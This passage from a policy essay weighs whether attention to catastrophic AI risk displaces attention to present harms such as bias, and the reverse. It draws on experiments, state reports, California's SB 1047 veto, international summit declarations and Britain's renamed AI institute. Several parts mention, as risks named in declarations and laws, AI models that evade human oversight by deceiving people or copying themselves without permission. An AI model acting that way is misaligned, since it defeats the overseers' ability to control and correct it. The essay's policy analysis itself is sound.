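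Kasirzadeh does not recommend dealing with present harms first either, and instead proposes two systems at once. In one, regulators in separate fields would watch for harms that build up and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for threats to the whole banking system. In the other, a central body would oversee the most advanced AI, with international monitoring modelled on the control of nuclear weapons. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to give "equal attention" to the two routes.

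Defending present victims on the grounds that present harms could lead to something larger creates another problem, because officials should then concentrate on the harms most likely to do so, such as attacks on power grids and floods of political deepfakes. A woman refused a mortgage by a biased program would come low on that list, although Vestager wanted governments to deal with cases like hers first.

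## Does concern about one kind of risk reduce concern about the other?

Benifei objected to the debate about extinction only "if it distracts" from other problems. Whether it does is an empirical question, and a handful of researchers have studied it since 2023. Most asked whether talk of catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. Hardly anyone has tested whether talk of present harms makes people care less about catastrophe.

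### The distraction argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues collected versions of the distraction argument from newspapers, blogs and the *Nature* editorial, and reconstructed it roughly like this:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - it increases hype about AI and investment in it
   - it lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation
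   - it lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks
   - it leads politicians to write proposals about future AI.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. Talk of existential risk therefore distracts from the harm AI does today.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is over whether they are true. The first is entirely empirical, and each of its four parts claims both that something is happening and that talk of extinction causes it. The second is partly empirical, because it assumes that time and money spent on one risk would otherwise have gone to the other.

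Swoboda and colleagues think most of the causal claims fail. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than talk of extinction does, and it probably also explains the surge in such talk. They also found little sign that companies talk only about the future. In February 2024, for example, Google's chief executive called biased output from the company's image generator "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. They dispute the second premise too, arguing that attention is not always zero-sum, although they accept that there may be some trade-offs.

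Their version is easier to refute than it needs to be, because it requires all four effects when one large effect would be enough to make the case. It also leaves out the simplest mechanism, which is that people and institutions can only attend to so much at once. Four researchers relied on this mechanism in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Noema, 2023). They added that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so interest in a topic can snowball. But they worried mainly that concern about extinction from AI would draw attention from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, rather than from other harms of AI.

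### Three experiments with news headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best test of the argument on members of the public. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

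Each participant belonged to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about the benefits of AI. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

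Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how much impact they would have. The table shows the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines. The P value is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because they were testing many hypotheses at once.

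| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
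| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read about extinction came to think AI was more capable of causing it. If anything, they also came to think AI was more capable of causing ordinary harm, the opposite of what we would expect if reading about extinction had distracted them from it. In every group, participants thought immediate risks were more likely than existential ones.

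One result does favour the distraction argument. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate risks by 0.42 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. The third experiment did not reproduce this result; its unadjusted P value was 0.45, which implies a true effect between about −0.2 and +0.4 points. A small distraction effect is still possible, but one as large as in the second experiment looks unlikely.

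Five headlines in one sitting are a poor imitation of three years of news coverage. A bigger limitation is that participants rated each danger on its own scale, so they could rate everything highly and never had to choose between dangers the way a minister with a fixed budget does. Hoes was more careful than the paper's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said that talk of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

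Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2023 reply to the extinction statement, responded to the paper by saying he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also distinguished individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi had studied, from the coalitions of campaigners that influence policy. He did not think distraction had happened among the coalitions either, because the two camps had often benefited from each other's work.

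### Searches, followers and grants

Swoboda and colleagues' evidence beyond opinion surveys comes partly from a 2023 review of five indicators. The reviewer asked whether interest in present harms fell after the risk of extinction from AI became a news story that spring, and considered none of the indicators conclusive.

| Indicator | What it showed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New policy | President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights | Nobody knows what the order would have contained otherwise, and introducing a bill is easy |
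| Google searches | Interest in algorithmic bias, and in most of the organisations that work on AI ethics, held steady or rose | Interest in AI as a whole was rising too |
| Twitter followers | Several prominent critics of extinction talk gained followers faster than before | A public quarrel can win followers for both sides without changing any policy |
| Grants | The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, after $570,000 over five years in 2021 | Grants can take months to approve, and the table of grants covered only two foundations |
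| Comparison with environmental policy | Rich countries reduced air pollution even as climate change became a major issue | They might have reduced it faster without the climate debate |

The reviewer also used a statistical model to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally. For most topics, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. The estimates rely on the assumption that nothing unmeasured drives both kinds of search, which the reviewer admitted was not true. Searches about copyright also cover many subjects besides AI.

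The Bletchley summit fits the distraction argument better. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects connected with catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting will naturally choose global problems, much as climate summits discuss global warming and leave air pollution to others.

The growth figures are all hard to interpret because AI as a whole was getting more attention. Suppose a legislature goes from 10 hearings a year on AI to 40, and its hearings on present harms go from 8 to 20. Present harms now get more than twice as many hearings, but their share has fallen from 80% to 50%. Whether concern about catastrophe has displaced any of the attention to present harms depends on how many of the extra hearings would have taken place without that concern, which can't be determined from a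 simple count. The review also stops in 2023, so it doesn't cover the much more intense debate of 2026.

### Do present harms crowd out catastrophe?

There is very little research on whether putting present harms first leads officials to neglect catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi had a suitable group for studying the question, because the people who read only about immediate risks also rated existential ones. But the text of their article gives effect sizes only for the extinction headlines. They have published their data, so someone else could calculate the effect of reading about immediate risks.

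A message test from the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, is sometimes relevant here, but it did not test whether concern about one kind of risk reduces concern about the other. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages.

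Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Mental health and inequality did worse, and existential risk came last. The low score for mental health was largely due to one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

This method forces people to choose, which Hoes and Gilardi's did not. But some message has to lose in each round, even if the respondent cares about all four. The test therefore shows that extinction is a weak recruiting message. It didn't measure worry, so it can't show whether hearing about jobs makes people less worried about extinction. The middling score for weapons also suggests that people may be put off by the idea of extinction in particular rather than by catastrophe in general.

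Trippenbach and colleagues hope for the opposite effect, arguing that anger about jobs and children could create demand for rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. If they are right, present harms would help get catastrophe onto the agenda, but nothing in their message test shows that people recruited by one concern go on to support action on the other. They also report that about 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about loss of control. That figure has held steady while some polls found growing concern about lost jobs and deepfakes, which is weak evidence against the idea that concern about present harms reduces concern about catastrophe.

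There is better evidence about what officials pay attention to. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, compared research papers that list AI risks with the reports of 18 committees that American states had set up to examine AI.

| Risk | Share of research papers that mention it | Share of state reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
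| Worse performance for some groups | 17% | 50% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 40% | 44% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

State officials were about as likely as researchers to discuss discrimination, and no committee discussed AI that pursues its own goals. This could be because concern about present harms crowded out concern about catastrophe. It could also be because the committees thought catastrophe far-fetched, or left it to the federal government because weapons and national security are federal matters. Mentions are also a crude measure of attention, since even a single line in a report counts as one.

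Economic hopes may take more attention from both kinds of risk than the two kinds take from each other. In the same reports, the committees discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks for almost every sector, and they listed no risks for farming. Eleven of the 18 gave economic growth as a reason for studying AI.

### Why public worry does not settle budgets

Psychologists use the term "finite pool of worry" for the idea that people can worry about only so much. The Covid-19 pandemic allowed researchers to test this idea because it gave everyone a large new worry at once. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen. Respondents rated climate change as a bigger threat than Covid-19.

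In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) measured both attention and worry, using surveys, news and Twitter posts in the United States, Italy and China. As Covid-19 spread, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. People may stay worried about a risk even when they read and talk about it less.

Hoes and Gilardi's ratings are much closer to measuring worry than attention. Their finding is consistent with worry expanding to cover more risks, but it doesn't settle whether attention can do the same. An official can worry about both biased software and engineered pandemics and still have time to work on only one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, similarly accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but treats agenda-setting,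 funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

Public worry may also have little influence on AI policy. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public gives an issue low priority, politicians, officials and lobbyists are freer to decide it among themselves. In their surveys in five countries, people ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and several other problems.

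Political scientists have studied attention in government more directly. Jennings, Bevan and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of the Core Functions of Government*, analysed the annual speeches in which leaders of six Western countries set out their plans, going back to 1945 in some cases. They measured how evenly each speech covered different topics with a statistic called entropy:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ)

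Here pᵢ is the share of the speech on topic i. A speech divided equally among four topics scores about 1.39. If one topic takes 70% and the other three take 10% each, the score falls to about 0.94.

Speeches became less diverse when leaders said more about the economy, defence, foreign affairs or running government. Jennings and colleagues estimate that giving half a speech to foreign affairs lowers its entropy, the measure of diversity, by about 0.52. The average was 2.4 in Britain and 2.1 in the United States. Civil liberties and technology were among the topics leaders included when the agenda was more varied. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since giving more room to an already large topic usually makes a speech less even. But speech length was fairly stable in most countries, so more time on a war did mean less on something else.

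The speeches end in 2008, before governments had AI policies, but they suggest that both kinds of AI risk compete for leaders' attention mainly with wars and recessions. They also suggest that the two kinds may not compete equally, because leaders always make time for defence but drop civil liberties and technology in a crisis. Officials can treat AI-designed weapons as a defence problem, while biased hiring software is more likely to count as civil liberties or technology.

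How much one risk crowds out the other probably depends on where in government the decision is made. Jennings and colleagues note that bureaucracies can work on hundreds of issues in parallel, while presidents and legislatures take up only a few at a time. A consumer agency can pursue AI scams while a defence laboratory studies AI and pathogens, without interfering with each other. The two risks are more likely to compete for legislative time, a minister's time, or the staff of a small agency. If a team of ten engineers spends the spring testing a model for knowledge of viruses, it cannot also spend those months testing for bias, and a microbiologist hired for the virus work will not help with discrimination law.

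### Is doom "stealing all the attention"?

In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, restated the distraction argument. In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), he said that people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but that he had "1,000 other things" on his mind. His main example was jobs. He wants governments to encourage companies to use AI to help workers rather than replace them, and fears that if the public conversation becomes "it's going to kill us all", there will be no room to discuss anything else.

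Mollick gave no figures, and "all the attention" is clearly too strong for lawmaking in the American states. They passed 144 new AI laws in 2025, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Two of these, in California and New York, were the safety laws for developers of frontier models. MultiState called them "headline-grabbing", which may explain why catastrophe can seem to dominate even though few state laws address it. Brennen (2026) reported in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* that the states had enacted more than 100 further AI laws by July 2026. Engine, a group that speaks for startups, says in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* that the year's bills focused on chatbots, children and high-risk uses, and that Illinois became the third state to pass a frontier safety law.

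Counting laws treats a minor rule on chatbot labels as equal to a major safety law, so the figures do not show where legislators spent their effort. They also do not show that anyone dealt with jobs, the issue Mollick cares about most, so he could be right about that issue even if he is wrong about attention in general. His concern about jobs does not fit neatly under present harms, because it is partly a forecast of what AI is "going to" do to employment.

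To confirm his complaint, a researcher would need to show that news about extinction reduced work on jobs policy or slowed its growth. Hearing schedules, committee staff time and agency budgets would be better measures of that work than headlines. The researcher could compare legislatures where extinction became a big issue with similar ones where it didn't, and look for officials who said they had shelved a jobs bill to make time for extinction. If work on jobs and on catastrophe rose together in the same places, that would count against his complaint.

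The researcher would also have to rule out more ordinary explanations. Legislators may avoid the subject because retraining is expensive, because employers oppose limits on automation, or because economists disagree about how many jobs are at risk. The public still seems concerned about jobs, which were the most persuasive theme in the Seismic test after more than two years of prominent warnings about extinction.

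## When did one concern push the other out of policy?

Vetoes, summit declarations and changes to an agency's remit are better evidence of what governments do than indirect measures such as surveys and search traffic, because officials usually explain these decisions in writing. A decision counts as displacement if officials dropped, narrowed or delayed a measure against one risk partly because they preferred to deal with the other.

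### The bill that Newsom vetoed

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophe. The vote was 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

It applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The computing threshold was ten times the EU's. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with a trillion parameters would cross it after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Developers of such models had to prevent four kinds of "critical harm":

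- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same toll from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
- other harms of similar severity.

The third item comes close to loss of control, although legislators did not use the term. The list did not include bias, privacy or deepfakes. A developer was also not responsible for harm caused by information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

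A developer covered by the bill would have had to:

1. Before training, protect the model from theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol, with a redacted copy for the public.
2. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, assess whether it could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to add safeguards.
3. Hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained.
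4. Hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and send the state attorney general a signed statement of compliance.
5. Report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The bill was much clearer than the EU's AI Act about unreleased models. Its duties began before training and expressly covered internal use.

### Newsom's reasons

The best-known objection in the veto message is that the bill did not consider whether a system is "deployed in high-risk environments", helps to make critical decisions or uses sensitive data. Newsom (2024) complained that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. The European Commission had made the same argument for application-based regulation in 2021, and France, Germany and Italy had used it against binding rules for models in November 2023.

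The objection has the same weakness in California as in Europe, since an attacker can ask an ordinary chatbot at home for help with a pathogen. It also somewhat misdescribes the bill. The developer of a large model that drafted emails had to take care that the model could not help kill large numbers of people, but the bill set no standards for the emails.

Newsom also objected that "smaller, specialized models" might be as dangerous as the large ones, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. This is a better point, since a cheap model trained on biological data could have fallen below both thresholds. But here Newsom was objecting that the bill did too little about catastrophic risk, and someone who held only this view would have asked the legislature for a wider bill. His third complaint was that the bill did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study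 of how AI systems and their abilities are developing.

Newsom acknowledged the danger. He wrote in the message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and disagreed with people who think there is no problem to solve. On the same day he asked three prominent academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help the state develop workable safeguards by studying frontier models and their risks.

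### What he signed instead

Newsom had signed a large batch of other AI bills in the preceding 30 days. California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) gives the total as 17 but lists 18:

| Subject | Bills | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | AB 1831, SB 1381, SB 926, SB 981 | Extend child pornography law to AI-made images, make it a crime to distribute realistic sexual fakes that cause serious distress, and require social media platforms to remove them |
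| Elections | AB 2355, AB 2655, AB 2839 | Require labels on AI-made political advertisements and restrict deceptive election content |
| Performers | AB 1836, AB 2602 | Limit the use of digital copies of living and dead people |
| Health care | AB 3030, SB 1120 | Require providers to disclose some AI-written messages to patients, and stop insurers from letting AI replace a clinician's decision |
| Privacy and openness | AB 1008, AB 2013, SB 942 | Clarify that privacy law covers personal data stored by AI, require developers to describe their training data, and help people to identify AI-made content |
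| Schools and definitions | AB 2876, SB 1288, AB 2885 | Promote AI literacy, set up a working group on AI in education, and define AI in state law |
| Government and infrastructure | SB 896 | Requires a state assessment of AI threats to critical infrastructure, and disclosure when the state uses generative AI in its communications |

Most of these deal with present harms. SB 1120 addresses a case much like Harris's example of an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and SB 926 and SB 981 would help the woman in her deepfake example. SB 896 is the exception, because its assessment must include threats that could cause mass casualties. Newsom ordered the state's emergency office to study water systems next, then communications. A study by a state office is much weaker than a legal duty on developers, but he still signed a bill that covers catastrophic risk on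 the day he vetoed SB 1047.

### Was the veto displacement?

Newsom stopped a live measure when he vetoed SB 1047, and some of the wording in his veto message suggests that a preference for work on present harms helped to cause the veto. He contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" and doubted that it would protect people from "real threats". Twelve days earlier, at a conference in San Francisco, he had said he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. He called some of the other bills on his desk "more surgical", according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024).

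The legislature had already passed SB 1047 and the 18 bills Newsom signed, so he could have signed all 19 without giving any up. If he preferred to deal with present harms, the preference showed in how much evidence he required. He accepted deepfakes as a reason for new law because people had already suffered from them, but he wanted more proof before regulating models that might help to kill thousands.

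There is at least as much evidence for another motive, protecting California's AI industry. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," Newsom said at the same conference. His veto message noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill because they feared it would hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). In its *Request for Veto* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce complained of liability, shutdown requirements and "unrealistic guarantees", although the bill required developers to take reasonable care, not to provide a guarantee.

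Newsom also had personal and financial ties to the industry. The Los Angeles Times article *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to his campaign against a recall. Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying state officials in the first half of 2024, though this covered dozens of other policies too. Newsom said of the bill that "it depends on who the last person on the call was". But industry pressure cannot explain all his decisions, because that year he also signed a law against "addictive feeds" for children, which a trade group representing Meta, Google and Amazon had opposed.

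A second veto helps to separate these motives. In October 2025 Newsom rejected SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which addressed a present harm. It would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). Newsom said he shared the sponsor's concern but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools", as HR Dive reported. In the first veto, a year earlier, he had complained of strict standards for "even the most basic functions".

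Governor Newsom seems to have vetoed both bills because he dislikes broad duties on business, whatever danger they address. This weakens the case that he vetoed SB 1047 because he cared more about present harms. But that case still has some support, since in 2024 he signed many narrower bills on present harms and no comparable bill that bound the developers of frontier models.

The veto of SB 1047 probably counts as displacement, but only barely. Newsom gave a preference for known and present dangers as one of his reasons, which is enough to meet the test, but the state's lead in AI was probably a bigger reason. The result was also closer to a delay than a permanent defeat, because exactly a year later Newsom signed a law on frontier models that built on a report he had called for, according to the California Governor's Office (2025).

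Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7 two weeks after he signed the frontier law, but nothing in his reported reasons suggests that he gave up worker protections to address catastrophic risk.

### From Seoul to New Delhi

Governments have held three more AI summits since Bletchley, in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). The Seoul texts discussed catastrophic risk in detail, but the New Delhi declaration did not address it.

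The organisers in Seoul had widened the agenda from safety to "safety, innovation and inclusivity", but ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU still wrote more about safety than about either of the other two. They also went further than the governments at Bletchley by describing particular dangers. Their statement, which appears in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), recognised that a model could pose "severe risks" if it helped non-state groups to make chemical or biological weapons. It said the same of models able or likely to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

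The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless somebody reduced them. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. This plan comes closer than anything else in the summit texts to an active measure against catastrophic risk.

The ministers also addressed present harms, though more vaguely. They called it "imperative to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks", nearly the same phrase Harris had used in London, and mentioned privacy, human rights and vulnerable groups. The agenda had widened, but it still included catastrophe.

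The change of direction was obvious in Paris, where the hosts called the meeting the AI Action Summit. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reports that JD Vance, the new US vice-president, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than "AI safety". Sixty-one signatories, including India, China, France and the African Union, backed a declaration in favour of safe, ethical, open and inclusive AI.

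The United States and Britain refused to sign. American officials said they wanted to avoid excessive regulation, although many observers blamed the references to inclusion and digital divides. Vance favored growth over safety. Britain cited national security and doubts about "global governance". Neither government argued that countries should help the victims of biased software before worrying about bioweapons.

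Observers disagree about where the Paris summit belongs in the sequence. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) groups it with Bletchley and Seoul as a meeting that put significant emphasis on frontier risks. Policymakers who spoke to Nolan for *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) thought it had begun the shift from governance to commerce. Vance's speech fits the second account better.

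The shift was complete in New Delhi. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), which the Embassy of India in Belgrade reproduces with its list of endorsers, has seven themes, including economic growth, skills, science, energy efficiency and access to AI resources. It does not contain the words "risk", "harm", "bias" or "safety". The table compares it with the statement from Seoul.

| Subject | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | New Delhi declaration, February 2026 |
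|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Help for non-state groups is a severe risk | Absent |
| Loss of control | Models that evade human oversight are a severe risk | Absent |
| Present harms | Covered in general terms, with references to privacy and human rights | Absent, apart from general support for "trustworthy" AI |
| Role of companies | Developers have a "particular responsibility" for safety | Support for "industry-led voluntary measures" |
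| Benefits of AI | Growth, public services, education and help for developing countries | The main subject |
| Next step | Proposals for thresholds of severe risk | Voluntary platforms, guides and principles |

Nearly two years after ministers promised to work on the thresholds, the countries left them out of their joint text, though individual governments may have continued the work.

According to Nolan, companies made two voluntary commitments in New Delhi. One was to publish anonymous statistics on how people use AI, mainly to help governments understand its effect on jobs and productivity. The other was to test their models better in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. Better testing might reduce a present harm, since a medical chatbot that works well in English could give dangerous advice in a less common language, but this commitment is small compared with everything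 governments left out.

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors" with great urgency, but that the official outcome included none of them. If concern about present harms had pushed loss of control off the agenda, the outcome should still have included child safety.

The summits therefore do not show one concern pushing the other out of policy. Officials seem to have dropped or at least delayed work on thresholds in favour of economic opportunity and development, but present harms lost their place on the agenda as well. India's electronics minister said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years, and some policymakers told Nolan that the New Delhi summit often felt like a trade fair.

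International rivalry is another possible explanation. Many governments feared dependence on American or Chinese companies and wanted AI systems of their own. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, rejected centralised oversight and urged other countries to build on American technology. The United States had turned down the Paris declaration, but it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China and Russia. The New Delhi declaration contained no call for restrictions on anyone, which presumably made it easier for all of them to accept.

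### What officials from poorer countries said

Ministers from Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia, the Philippines and India signed the Seoul statement, including its passages on biological weapons and on models that evade human oversight. In the same document, they asked for help with skills, research and access to AI. The statement therefore does not fit well with the idea that catastrophe dropped off the agenda because poorer countries joined the discussion and wanted to talk about development.

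Ivan John Uy, the Philippine technology secretary, said it was crucial that governments "prioritize safety, foster innovation, and ensure inclusivity", according to *DICT Philippines participates in AI Seoul Summit* (2024). He presented the three aims together and did not say that safety should wait until his country had caught up.

Neither piece of evidence is strong. Uy's sentence closely follows the summit's official slogan, and a minister may sign a negotiated text without being willing to fund what it calls for. All the countries just named except Nigeria later endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which mentioned neither danger. Still, these governments accepted a text that covered both catastrophe and development, so concern for development did not have to replace concern about catastrophe.

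India is the best example of a government that changed its emphasis. It signed the statement on severe risks in Seoul and then, as host, chose a programme built around "People, Planet and Progress". The official text took a narrower view of AI than the Seoul statement, which had covered development alongside the risks. Indian media nevertheless presented the change as a wider view, and The Week wrote that India had "widened the lens" to bring out AI's effects on development.

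### Britain drops bias from its AI institute's work

The clearest case of one concern displacing the other was in Britain, where present harms lost priority. Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes plans to test whether a model could help attackers, how it affected society, how well its safeguards worked, and whether it had abilities that could lead to loss of control. The tests of effects on society were to cover privacy, psychological effects, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. According to Meyer, the institute also invited grant applications on such subjects.

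A few days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but will study "the most serious risks posed by the technology". It gives chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples.

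Kyle denied that much had changed. In the same announcement he said that the institute's work "won't change", and he told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had "always focused on", according to Parallel Parliament (2025). This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan, which included bias and discrimination under one of its four headings. The institute may have done little on them, in which case the loss was smaller than it looked. But Kyle removed them from its remit, so the first two parts of the test are met.

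The third part is unusually easy to settle, because Kyle explained the choice in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would leave bias to other programmes and "rather" concentrate on the most serious risks, to build up evidence that would help keep the country safe. Kyle stated the preference directly, whereas with SB 1047 it has to be inferred from a few phrases in a veto message.

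Some of the risks that Kyle prioritised were present harms, which makes it harder to say that one concern pushed the other out. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on matters such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. These images and AI-assisted fraud already have victims whom the police can identify. Kyle was favouring security, which covers pension theft and engineered pandemics but not biased hiring software.

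Catastrophic risk remained part of the work. Meyer reported that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on AI that runs out of control, but Kyle's letter, written ten days after the announcement, contradicts this. In it, Kyle warned that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and said that Britain "cannot afford to ignore them". According to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the institute's first grant fund under its new name offered researchers up to £200,000 for work that included keeping AI under human oversight and control.

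Kyle may have had other motives. Meyer saw the new remit as part of a British effort to align with Donald Trump, who had just revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, removing protections against both kinds of risk. The government also wanted economic growth. It announced an agreement with Anthropic on the same day, and Kyle said the changes would help "to unleash AI and grow the economy". Either motive could explain the timing and still be consistent with the preference in Kyle's letter.

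The government's best defence is that it was dividing the work sensibly. Kyle wrote in his letter that his department was already dealing with bias elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop ways to reduce discrimination, and an AI assurance programme meant to ensure that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. If these had taken over the institute's tasks, the work would not have been lost.

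Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told Meyer that the government seemed to be signalling that bias and discrimination were no longer a priority, and that it was unclear whether there was still a plan to address them. Kyle's letter answered this only in part. Support for companies that want fairer software is useful, but the 2023 plan had also promised that government staff with no commercial interest in the result would test the most advanced models for bias. Kyle did not say who would now run those tests. On that evidence, the renaming displaced work on a harm that people already suffer, because Britain gave up independent testing of the most advanced models for bias.

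## When did governments deal with both?

Britain could have kept testing models for bias while studying weapons and loss of control. Other governments have worked on present harms and catastrophic risk at the same time. President Biden covered both in one executive order, with separate duties for each. The governments that met at Bletchley named both in one declaration and backed a shared scientific report. California passed a separate law for each in 2025, and the EU's AI Act has a separate set of rules for each.

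### Biden's executive order

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023, two days before Harris's London speech. The order has separate sections on security, workers, civil rights and consumers, each with its own deadlines and responsible agencies.

To address catastrophic risk, Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that might seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. His examples of the danger were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and using deception to evade human control. American policy therefore covered loss of control before the EU's AI Act did.

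The duty applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, until the Commerce Department chose its own technical criteria. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was only 10^23. By the usual rule of thumb, a biological model with 10 billion parameters would cross it after training on about 1.7 trillion units of sequence. Such a model would probably fall outside both the EU's rules and California's SB 1047.

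A company had to tell the government about:

- its training plans and how it protected the training from attackers
- who held the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and how they were kept safe
- the results of its red-team tests.

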